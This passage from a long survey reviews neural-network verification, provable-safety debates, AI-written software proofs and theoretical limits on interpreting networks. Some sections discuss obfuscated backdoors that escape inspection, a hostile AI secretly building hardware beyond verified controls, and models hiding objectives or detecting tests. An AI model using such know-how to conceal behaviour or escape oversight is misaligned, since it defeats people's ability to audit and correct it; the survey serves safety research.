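Before 2017, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues then extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, to create Reluplex. This program represents each neuron by its values before and after ReLU. It temporarily allows the two values to be inconsistent with ReLU, corrects the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when necessary.

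Katz and colleagues tested their verification method on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. They proved, among other things, that the networks always report no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

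The competition's winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branching. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These are some of its results:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone's motion is stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A whole region of inputs gets one label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
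| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice suits the situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives small changes to an image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to one pixel, several or all | 18 | 0 | 0 |

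A network's size, its type, the number of inputs that may vary and how far they may vary all affect what a solver can prove. The image results are also local. A proof that small changes to one photograph of a dog leave its label unchanged doesn't cover another photograph of the same dog.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, but this reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Ladner and colleagues list image classifiers trained so that solvers could certify them against changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value. These classifiers got about 57% of ordinary test images right, and α,β-CROWN could certify a correct answer for about 35%.

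Claimed proofs also need checking. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can test a claimed proof only if another tool finds a counterexample to it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, lost points for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding is another complication, because many solvers assume exact arithmetic, while real networks use rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that others can check.

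### Transformers and text

Attention is harder to bound than an MLP because it multiplies and divides quantities that are all uncertain at once, as *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) explains. A solver can make a ReLU neuron exactly linear by fixing it as on or off, but the product of two uncertain numbers stays nonlinear however narrow their ranges. Splitting those ranges further therefore tightens the bounds without making them exact.

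The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and three attention heads, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly. Their designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. The designers also left out images that a simple method could verify and those for which an attack had found a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 remaining images, compared with 123 for the winner. ACT's result may be unreliable, because a set with few known counterexamples is a poor test of whether a tool accepts false properties, and ACT was penalised for ten answers elsewhere.

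The sentence classifiers come closest to the concerns people have about chatbots. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. To build this benchmark, researchers generated paraphrases of each question, used a language model to turn each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The solver then had to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

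But some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. A proof may also miss a real question, because the box may leave out paraphrases that nobody generated. The proof covers only the classifier, which has 4,000 parameters, and not the much larger language model that produces its 30 input numbers. Nobody has a suitable box for a chatbot that accepts any text.

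### Guaranteed Safe AI

A safety property often concerns what happens in the world after the network gives its output. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

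Suppose an AI steers a warehouse robot that must never hit a shelf. The world model might include a top speed of 2 metres per second and brakes that slow the robot by at least 1 metre per second each second. The robot can then stop within 2 metres, so the verifier has to show that the AI always brakes while the robot is more than 2 metres from a shelf. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a complete model of the world, but they want it to be cautious where feasible. If wet floors could halve the braking, the model should use the halved figure, which raises the stopping distance to 4 metres. The guarantee would still fail if something missing from the model, such as spilled oil, reduced the braking further.

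The competition included a small working example, a controller for a simulated drone whose motion is itself approximated by a small neural network. The best solvers proved 68 of the 80 stability properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real drone behaves like the simulated one.

### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification will not give strong guarantees about AI in the real world. He writes that we have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology, and that even if we did, it would be very hard to get models and starting data accurate enough for a prover to use. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed limitations that engineers have understood for decades.

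Steve Omohundro, who has worked with the physicist Max Tegmark on provably safe systems, replied that engineers can design systems so that a proof is possible, rather than having to verify whatever system they are given. He also said that physicists already know all the fundamental laws behind everyday experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models of its subject.

Another commenter doubted that the fundamental laws help much. Someone who knew only those laws, and had never seen water freeze, couldn't in practice predict which kinds of ice form under pressure. Engineers use approximations that they have checked by experiment, and they add safety margins for what those approximations leave out. A defender of Omohundro's point answered that physicists know what each approximation omits and can calculate more accurately if they need to. That may be true, but a proof needs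 a limit on the error of every approximation it uses, and knowing the exact laws doesn't provide that limit.

The most telling objection in the discussion is that, even with no physics involved, proving software safe can require a model of everything the software might reach. A programmer can prove that software has no buffer overflows, a common security flaw. It is far harder to prove that it will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that sets off an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, because the proof would need a model of that server. Biology would be harder still to model. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says the biological models that some proposals require would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

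Omohundro told a commenter that he wants to prove that software, cryptography and hardware can withstand attacks by AI, and to use verified hardware to limit how much computing power an AI can get. This is a narrower aim than proving that a brain-like system would always act safely, which the commenter had asked about. The commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own equipment in secret, and Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. His long-term designs need every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the time before that exists to be the most dangerous.

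Dickson's objection is much weaker for a robot with one job and simple mechanics than for a general assistant, whose effects depend on what people do with its answers.

### Verifying the code that an AI writes or checks

Formal verification has advanced fastest on ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who worked on compact proofs for transformers, co-wrote it with others.

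The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs to see if it crashes. For 239 of these test programs, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs are about 180 million lines long and that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Eight days later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reported a machine-checked proof about a complete program for x86, a more widely used type of processor that is harder to model.

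A proof checker rejects any invalid proof that a language model writes, as Kleppmann notes in *Prediction* (2025), so nobody has to trust Claude here. The same would apply if an AI wrote new code along with a proof. But the proof covers only the program, not what Claude's own network would do with a different request. A program that secretly sent a user's passwords to a stranger could also meet this specification, as long as it never crashed.

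Tegmark suggests a way to connect the two kinds of verification. His talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that extracted the algorithm a small network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it as Python code. His team then proved that the code adds numbers of any size correctly. Users would have to run the code instead of the network, so this works only for abilities that someone can extract as a readable program.

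### What cheap proof changes

AI removes much of the labour of verification by writing verifiers, as well as proofs that used to take experts years. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built a verifier called Vibecheck in two months, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. It came a close second in the 2026 competition and had no penalties in the main track.

Better provers can't remove the worst-case difficulty of large networks. Unless NP = coNP, some true statements about ReLU networks have no short proof. Trained networks may avoid the worst cases, as the ACAS Xu networks did, and an AI might discover much better bounds for attention. But solvers still leave many questions unanswered about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

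Making proofs easier to produce also makes the choice of what to prove more important. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. AI can help with some of this work. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (2026), Sosso, Arora and Spitters found that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a programming benchmark. Each of those problems is a request for a program with a well-defined task, and a person can compare the specification with the request.

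Specifying "never mislead the user" would require defining, for every conversation the model might have, what the user believes, what is true, and which omissions matter.

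## What has been proved about the limits of explaining networks

No known method can quickly verify properties of every ReLU network, because the problem is NP-complete. Researchers have proved similar limits on explaining networks. Finding a circuit can take too long, several explanations can pass the same tests, and someone can build a network whose weights hide what it does. How far each limit applies to a trained model depends on the assumptions in its proof.

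### How hard it is to find a circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) turned the search for circuits in MLPs into precise problems. In one of them, we are given a network M, an input x and a whole number u, and must find a set C of at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), or report that none exists. Here C(x) is the output after deleting every neuron outside C.

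Checking whether a circuit matches the network on one input takes a single run, but finding such a circuit is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, every algorithm for this problem is impractically slow on some large networks. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means verifying it on all of them. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look right on a test set often fail elsewhere.

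Finding a circuit remains hard even when the network is shallow and the circuit is small, although some hard problems become manageable when one quantity is small. Trying every set of 10 neurons in a network of 10,000 would mean checking about 3 × 10³³ sets. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no algorithm avoids this kind of growth in general, even if the depth, the largest weight, the numbers of inputs and outputs and the size of the circuit are all small. The proof assumes a further standard conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1].

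Approximation doesn't help much either, because no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of the smallest size the user chooses. Algorithms that may occasionally fail or run slowly face similar barriers. A cruder guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times the smallest size, could still be possible.

Some related questions are easy. Researchers can find neurons that respond to one set of examples but not another just by running the examples and checking which neurons respond. Labelling neurons, as Cammarata does, is therefore much easier than working out which of them together produce a behaviour.

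Another question becomes manageable when it concerns only a small group of neurons. Suppose researchers pick a group and ask whether the network's output for a given input would stay the same whichever few of those neurons were deleted. If the group has 20 neurons, there are at most about a million combinations to try, however large the rest of the network is.

Researchers can also quickly find a circuit that contains at least one neuron it needs. They list the neurons and delete them from the top until the output changes. The neuron whose deletion changes the output is a breaking point, and the circuit is that neuron and everything below it. By repeatedly halving the list, they can find such a point among a million neurons in about 20 runs of the network. But the circuit may also contain many neurons it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automated method, which deletes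 one component at a time, is good at finding such circuits but unlikely to find truly minimal ones.

These hardness results concern the worst case. The proofs encode known hard problems as networks, and a network trained on text may be very different. For example, trained networks might contain so many circuits for the same job that a simple search soon finds one. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. That evidence is indirect, since a method can fail for reasons other than the difficulty of the problem. Verification is just as hard in the worst case, yet solvers settled every ACAS Xu problem. The theorems are a good reason not to expect one fast method for all networks, but they don't show that any particular model can't be explained.

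### Circuits that come with a proof

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use the verifier α,β-CROWN to find circuits with guarantees. They place a circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and treat the pair as one larger network. They then use the verifier to try to prove that the two sets of logits never differ by more than a chosen tolerance, for any small change to the images in a batch. To find a circuit, they start from the whole network and try deleting each component in turn, keeping a deletion only if the proof still succeeds.

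They compared this with the same search using sampled inputs in place of proofs. It took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region:

| Images | Components in the sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Components in the proved circuit | Time to find the proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
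| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits always held and were only slightly larger. This is the best evidence so far that worst-case hardness needn't prevent useful guarantees, though the networks are small image classifiers and each proof covers only a small neighbourhood around particular images. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead aims to guarantee that the search would return the same circuit after a limited change to the examples that define the behaviour.

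### One network, several circuits

A circuit can be proved to match a network without being the only one that does. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example that uses exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, and the network combines all six with exclusive-or. Repeated terms cancel, so the output is always x₂.

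Of the 64 possible sets of components, 16 give the right output for every input. Five of these have no unnecessary components. One is the first component alone, and the other four pair either copy of x₁ with either copy of x₁ ⊕ x₂. The smallest set is an obvious choice here, but the four pairs describe a different computation that works just as well.

A single circuit can also have several interpretations. For inputs of 0 or 1, the toy network that adds ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) computes exclusive-or. One neuron detects "x₁ and not x₂", and the other detects "x₂ and not x₁". The last step could be either "or" or another exclusive-or, because these differ only when both neurons are active, which no input causes. An experimenter could distinguish them only by forcing both neurons on.

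In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested how often more than one explanation fits the same network by enumerating every candidate explanation of small networks trained on toy tasks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), Méloux's team found that several circuits, several interpretations and several algorithms could satisfy the field's usual criteria at once.

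Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of tokens. They varied how common the tokens were and ran an automated search three times for each condition, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found for only one frequency also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the search was picking different versions of one mechanism.

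Their methods can detect a real difference between circuits. When they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the same methods correctly showed that the rules used different components. So two different circuit diagrams of a language model aren't necessarily rival explanations, and a reviewer should put more trust in the parts that turn up in repeated searches. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

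Separately trained networks can solve the same task with different mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small recurrent networks that all learned, with perfect accuracy, to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. The smallest set of neurons that carried the answer contained two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. However, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which two networks must match neuron by neuron, apart from order and scale. Their activations in neighbouring layers must agree up to a linear map and a shift, the task must be hard enough, and both networks must make real use of their nonlinear functions. If large models meet these conditions, their mechanisms would vary less than the toy examples suggest.

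### When any algorithm fits any network

Causal abstraction is an attempt to define exactly when a network implements an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a map τ that translates states of the network L into states of a simpler algorithm H, and a map ω that translates changes to one into changes to the other. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

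τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted change i. Someone who changes the network and translates the result must get the same answer as someone who translates the change and runs the algorithm.

One network takes four numbers and checks whether the statements x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false. Its first layer contains ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are equal only when x₁ = x₂, and a similar pair for the other two numbers. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first statement is true and the second is false, so the answer is no. If an experimenter replaces the first pair of activations with those from the input 0, 1, 0, 0, both statements count as false, and the algorithm predicts that the answer will change to yes. The network passes the test if it agrees with the algorithm after every such swap.

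In this example, each statement has its own neurons. When a network spreads information across many neurons, researchers convert a layer's activations into new coordinates with a reversible function called an alignment map. They swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back. The standard method uses rotations as alignment maps and trains them so that the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

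Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes meaningless if researchers may use any reversible map. Every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, as all texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
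- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough room to arrange the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The second condition lets the map identify the input from the activations. The map can then compute what the algorithm would do and, by the third condition, select activations that make the network do it. In effect, the network only outputs the result of an algorithm that the map runs.

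The experiments went beyond the theorem by showing that the maps also worked on networks that couldn't do the task. The researchers gave Pythia models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Models with random weights can't do this, but with a flexible enough map, they agreed with the proposed algorithm after 100% of swaps. When the maps were rotations, agreement was nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

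The theorem shows that a map exists but doesn't guarantee that it would work on new data. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that hadn't appeared in training, agreement was low. An explanation that fits only the examples used to find it deserves little trust, so researchers should test maps on inputs of a different kind. Geiger and colleagues also think generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which maps to allow. Philosophers faced a version of this question decades ago, when "triviality arguments" persuaded many of them that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if the mapping is loose enough.

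### Restrict, simplify or accept

The most common reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. This restriction rules out the theorem's construction, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly, and a further result shows that the restriction isn't enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with one neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. Another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

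Suppose the gender neuron is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the model predicts a plural verb when the value along the verb's direction is above zero. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5), so the model predicts "is" after both. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces the two numbers with their sum and difference, apart from a constant factor. If an experimenter keeps the man's difference (−0.5) and inserts the woman's sum (0.5), the result converts back to (0, 0.5), and the model predicts "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the gender neuron affects nothing.

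Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. Using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they also found such features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. Success under intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, even with simple maps.

Another reply is to prefer simpler explanations, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map. Compact proofs avoid part of this problem, because a map that works like a giant lookup table would make the proof about as long as one that runs the network on every input. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that causal abstraction is also too strict, because an explanation either passes or fails, and favours distance measures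 that allow partial success.

Researchers could also accept several explanations of the same network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict or control the network. This is reasonable for safety work if the explanations agree on every input that matters. Relying on agreement over tested inputs alone is dangerous, because the 2032 model still fits a harmless explanation today.

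### Networks that hide what they do

An adversary can deliberately make a network much harder to explain. A hash function can keep testers from finding a trigger, and cryptographers believe that a method called obfuscation could also keep anyone who reads the weights from finding the branch that responds to the trigger.

Obfuscation scrambles a program without changing its outputs. If two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their scrambled versions apart noticeably better than by guessing. This result relies on unproved but widely studied assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard. A network can imitate any program that runs in a limited number of steps, so the same limit applies to anyone who inspects a network's weights.

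*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies backdoors as a game. An attacker changes a function so that it misbehaves on a trigger, and a defender who has the changed function must recognise the trigger when it appears as an input. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, which favours the defender.

If computing power is unlimited, defending against backdoors is exactly as hard as learning the function from examples. A defender who could learn the function from clean examples could build a clean copy and watch for inputs on which the copy and the original disagree. With limited computing power, defence can be easier than learning, but it becomes impossible when the permitted functions are rich enough to support obfuscation, as large neural networks are in principle.

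These results concern what an attacker could build. They don't show that gradient descent would produce an obfuscated network on its own, and finding a flaw that hasn't been obfuscated doesn't require breaking cryptography. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, the results do rule out an efficient method that exposes every hidden behaviour in every finished network.

The obvious reply is to observe training, as ARC hopes to do. A developer can do this for its own models, but an outside reviewer who receives only the finished weights would need the training records and a way to confirm that they match the weights. The reviewer could also approve only networks whose developers supply an explanation that anyone can check. Obfuscation doesn't defeat that rule, because a network that nobody can explain would be rejected, but today the rule would exclude every large language model.

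## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists the nine cases in the order of the preceding sections and shows the largest network on which each kind of mathematics has given a useful result.

| Case | Mathematics | Kind of claim | Largest network | Main assumption | Safety question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition and groups | Representation theory | Explanation tested by ablation; theorems about simplified training | One-layer transformer | An exact symmetry, known in advance | Is a new ability forming before tests show it? |
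| Compact proofs | Linear algebra, worst-case bounds | Proved lower limit on accuracy | One-layer transformer with no MLP | Every input is equally likely | How often does the model fail? |
| Random networks | Probability theory | Estimate, with a theorem about its average error | About 330,000 weights | Random weights, normally distributed inputs | How likely is a rare failure? |
| Trained networks (ARC) | Probability and complexity theory | Estimate without proof | 32 parameters | Surprising behaviour has a short explanation that an algorithm can find | Would the model fail on inputs that testers can't produce? |
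| Superposition | High-dimensional geometry | Theorems about idealised networks; fitted features | Claude 3 Sonnet | Features are sparse and add as directions | Does the model represent something harmful? |
| Belief states and counting | Hidden Markov models, geometry of curves | Fitted description, partly tested by intervention | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Researchers know what the model has to track | Does the model track whether it is being tested? |
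| Singular learning theory | Algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics | Estimate, exact only in the limit of unlimited data | 9 billion parameters | Training resembles Bayesian learning | Will good behaviour carry over to new inputs? |
| Formal verification | Logic and optimisation | Guarantee for every permitted input | 138 million parameters | Someone can state the permitted inputs and the property | Can an attacker cause a failure? |
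| Limits on explanation | Complexity theory, cryptography | Theorems, mostly about the worst case | Any size | P ≠ NP, or stronger conjectures | Can a hidden behaviour escape inspection? |

### What drives the cost

The number of parameters poorly predicts how much computation these methods need. A verifier can answer a question about a network with 138 million parameters but run out of time on a transformer with 70,000. The computation needed for a compact proof depends on how many cases its explanation leaves unresolved. Going from lists of four numbers to lists of 20 multiplied the possible inputs by 2⁹⁶, yet the cubic proof took under two minutes.

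Extra width even helps cumulant propagation relative to sampling. Wu and colleagues show that their basic algorithm needs computation of at most a constant times Lnᴷ⁺¹, for L hidden layers of width n and cumulants up to order K. When K is 3, doubling the width multiplies that limit by 16 and cuts the mean squared error to about an eighth. Sampling would need 32 times as much computation for the same improvement, because each run takes four times as much and it needs eight times as many runs.

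Compact proofs, cumulant propagation and the analysis of ARC's tiny networks, by contrast, get harder as networks get deeper. The algebra studies and the work on line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku required mainly researchers' time, and nobody has a formula for how that time grows.

### What happens to the part left out

Almost every method simplifies the network, so a reviewer needs to know how the method accounts for what it leaves out. Compact proofs and verifiers limit how much the omitted details could change the result. If that limit is too loose, the proved accuracy is near zero or the solver can't determine whether the property holds, so the failure is obvious.

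The Alignment Research Center (ARC) estimates the effect of the parts of a network it hasn't explained, usually by presuming that they are unrelated. A wrong estimate looks just like a right one, and an estimate for a single network can be right by luck. For its 432-parameter network, ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy, then averaging the squared error of a method's accuracy estimates over many noisy copies. This is a sensible check, but it requires knowing the true accuracy of each copy, which nobody could measure if failures were one in a billion.

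Researchers usually measure how much sparse autoencoders, neuron descriptions and fits to belief states capture, but they don't examine the rest, which can matter more than the measure suggests. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that when researchers replaced one layer's activations with a leading sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the language model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Most papers reported the same damage on a linear scale, which made it look small. The estimates rely on extrapolated scaling curves and the autoencoders of 2024, but the point about linear scales still holds.

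The part that an explanation captures may not be real either. In 2009 neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons it made. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternatives. The belief-state researchers did something like this when they shuffled the correct beliefs among the sequences, but many neuron descriptions haven't been tested in a comparable way.

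### Assumptions that fail in a language model

The assumptions of known symmetry, random weights, normally distributed inputs and unlimited data all fail in a deployed language model, though some fail worse than others. Symmetry doesn't hold for language as a whole, but it holds approximately for months and musical chords, and researchers can measure how closely. They can also check whether an estimate from singular learning theory has stabilized as the sampler becomes more sensitive, which it had not in Pythia-1B.

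Random weights are a worse problem, because training makes the weights non-random. ARC has a plan for tracking that change but no worked example of any size. Normally distributed inputs are also a poor model of what people type into a chatbot. But Wu and colleagues name settings where developers can formally specify the inputs and the loss, including board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments. A network that controls a simulated robot is therefore a more realistic next target for these estimates than a chatbot.

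Formal verification needs none of the four assumptions. It works on whatever weights training produced, and the difficult part is choosing which inputs to cover and which property to prove.

### Who defines harm

For the clock-addition and Max-of-K networks, failure simply means giving the wrong number. Harm has no such ready-made definition, so somebody has to supply one. In formal verification, a person writes the specification, and ARC's plan relies on a detector for catastrophic outputs. Researchers who label neurons don't define harm formally and instead rely on a person to notice worrying labels. This works better for a neuron that detects bomb-making instructions than for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

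In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training an AI model to help with the definition. People could ask this "oversight assistant" whether another model has an objective it wouldn't disclose. The assistant would help turn the question into a testable criterion and then produce data that satisfy it. But people would still have to judge whether the criterion matches what they meant.

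### Strength against size

The claims in the table tend to be weaker for larger networks. Researchers have found features in some of the largest models, but can claim only that their descriptions fit the inputs they tried. Most proofs that cover a network's whole range of inputs are about networks that would be useless as products. ARC thinks the field has done too little work on "fully understanding slightly complex models" and too much on partly understanding enormous ones.

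Formal verification is an exception to the trade-off between the strength of a claim and the size of the network. It provides the strongest kind of claim, a proof, about a network of 138 million parameters, which is possible because each proof covers only small changes to one photograph. The range of inputs is therefore a third factor in the trade-off, and that range is very wide for a chatbot that accepts any text.

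ARC's trained networks depart from this pattern in the other direction. An estimate is a weaker claim than a proof, yet researchers have produced good estimates only for networks much smaller than those with compact proofs. This is partly because ARC sets a different standard. By the operation counts given earlier, the cubic proof for Max-of-K takes about as much computation as four runs of the network. Four random runs would typically estimate the accuracy to within 1.4 percentage points, whereas the proved figure was 4.6 points too low. ARC would count the proof as worse than sampling. But four runs couldn't prove that the accuracy is above 95%, so neither standard replaces the other.

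Cammarata reports a different exception. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, a single neuron gets no harder to describe as models grow, but the number of neurons someone has to read for each token still rises. His claim is also a working hypothesis about readability and doesn't guarantee anything about behaviour.

### Finding harm and ruling it out

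Partial understanding of a network is far more useful for finding a harmful mechanism than for ruling one out. One example is enough to show that a model contains such a mechanism, but an auditor who wants to show that there is none has to account for the whole network, or at least limit what the unexplained part can do.

Research on "unlearning" shows the difference. Developers use unlearning methods to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, which then does badly on tests of that knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models that such methods had trained to forget facts about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. They didn't need to understand the rest of the network to cast serious doubt on the claim that the knowledge was gone. But if a method had passed their examination,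 they could have concluded only that they hadn't found the knowledge where they looked.

Suppose a harmful mechanism uses 20 neurons and an auditor reads a random tenth of the network. The auditor has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of reading at least one of the 20, but may not recognise it as part of something harmful, because a neuron that detects a date or a politician's name looks harmless by itself. Descriptions can also leave out rare uses. Tigges and colleagues mention a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado mode". The description "Colorado" would be right nearly every time that neuron fired, but it would leave out this mode.

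The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers what an auditor would need to check a network piece by piece. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls it "extremely bad" to rule out deception by arguing that no single neuron can be deceptive, because deception would depend on how the neurons interact. The pieces of a good decomposition must be simple and unable to "conspire", or combine to produce a bad outcome. ARC makes this precise by asking for pieces that are independent of one another.

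That requirement is the right one, but ARC meets it only in a weak sense. Its estimates combine terms that are "subjectively" uncorrelated, meaning that a clever reasoner with limited computing power would see no reason to expect a correlation. Compact proofs allow for any correlation within the known limits, while neuron descriptions address only the demand for simplicity.

An auditor also needs a rule for where one piece ends and the next begins. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field has no adequate account of this. CarolusRenniusVitellius used to think of circuits as competing for survival during training, roughly as organisms do under natural selection, and regarded the exact definition of a circuit as a detail to fill in later. But the predictions varied greatly depending on what counted as a circuit and what counted as its environment.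 CarolusRenniusVitellius now considers the definition the main problem and suggests starting with parts of the network that training keeps or discards together.

The field has too many definitions. The complexity results, causal abstraction and the criteria of Ayonrinde and Jaburi each set a different test, so "this model has no harmful circuit" could be true under one definition and false under another. A reviewer can avoid the problem by asking for a claim about the model's outputs, such as a limit on how often a detector flags them, because the meaning of that claim doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the network.

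Partial understanding can support such a claim if something else limits the harm the unexplained part could cause, such as a proved bound on the effect of the unexplained weights or a restriction on what the system can do. Developers who treat interpretability as one defence among several also benefit from finding some harmful mechanisms, even if others remain.

### Must a person understand the explanation?

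The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes most interpretability research as aiming for a partial understanding that people can hold. ARC wants a full understanding held by an algorithm, and says its approach is "perhaps not" interpretability. For some purposes, the algorithm's understanding would be enough. If a developer could calculate a model's failure rate and train the model to lower it, nobody would need to know why the rate had been high. But people would still need to understand what the detector counts as a failure.

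If people can't follow an explanation, they need some other reason to trust it. For proofs, a proof checker provides that reason, but ARC's advice has no equivalent safeguard. ARC considered a version of its principle in which the estimator could verify the advice, but this would multiply the estimator's running time by at least the number of parameters in the network. For a model with a billion parameters, the estimator would take at least a billion times longer, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

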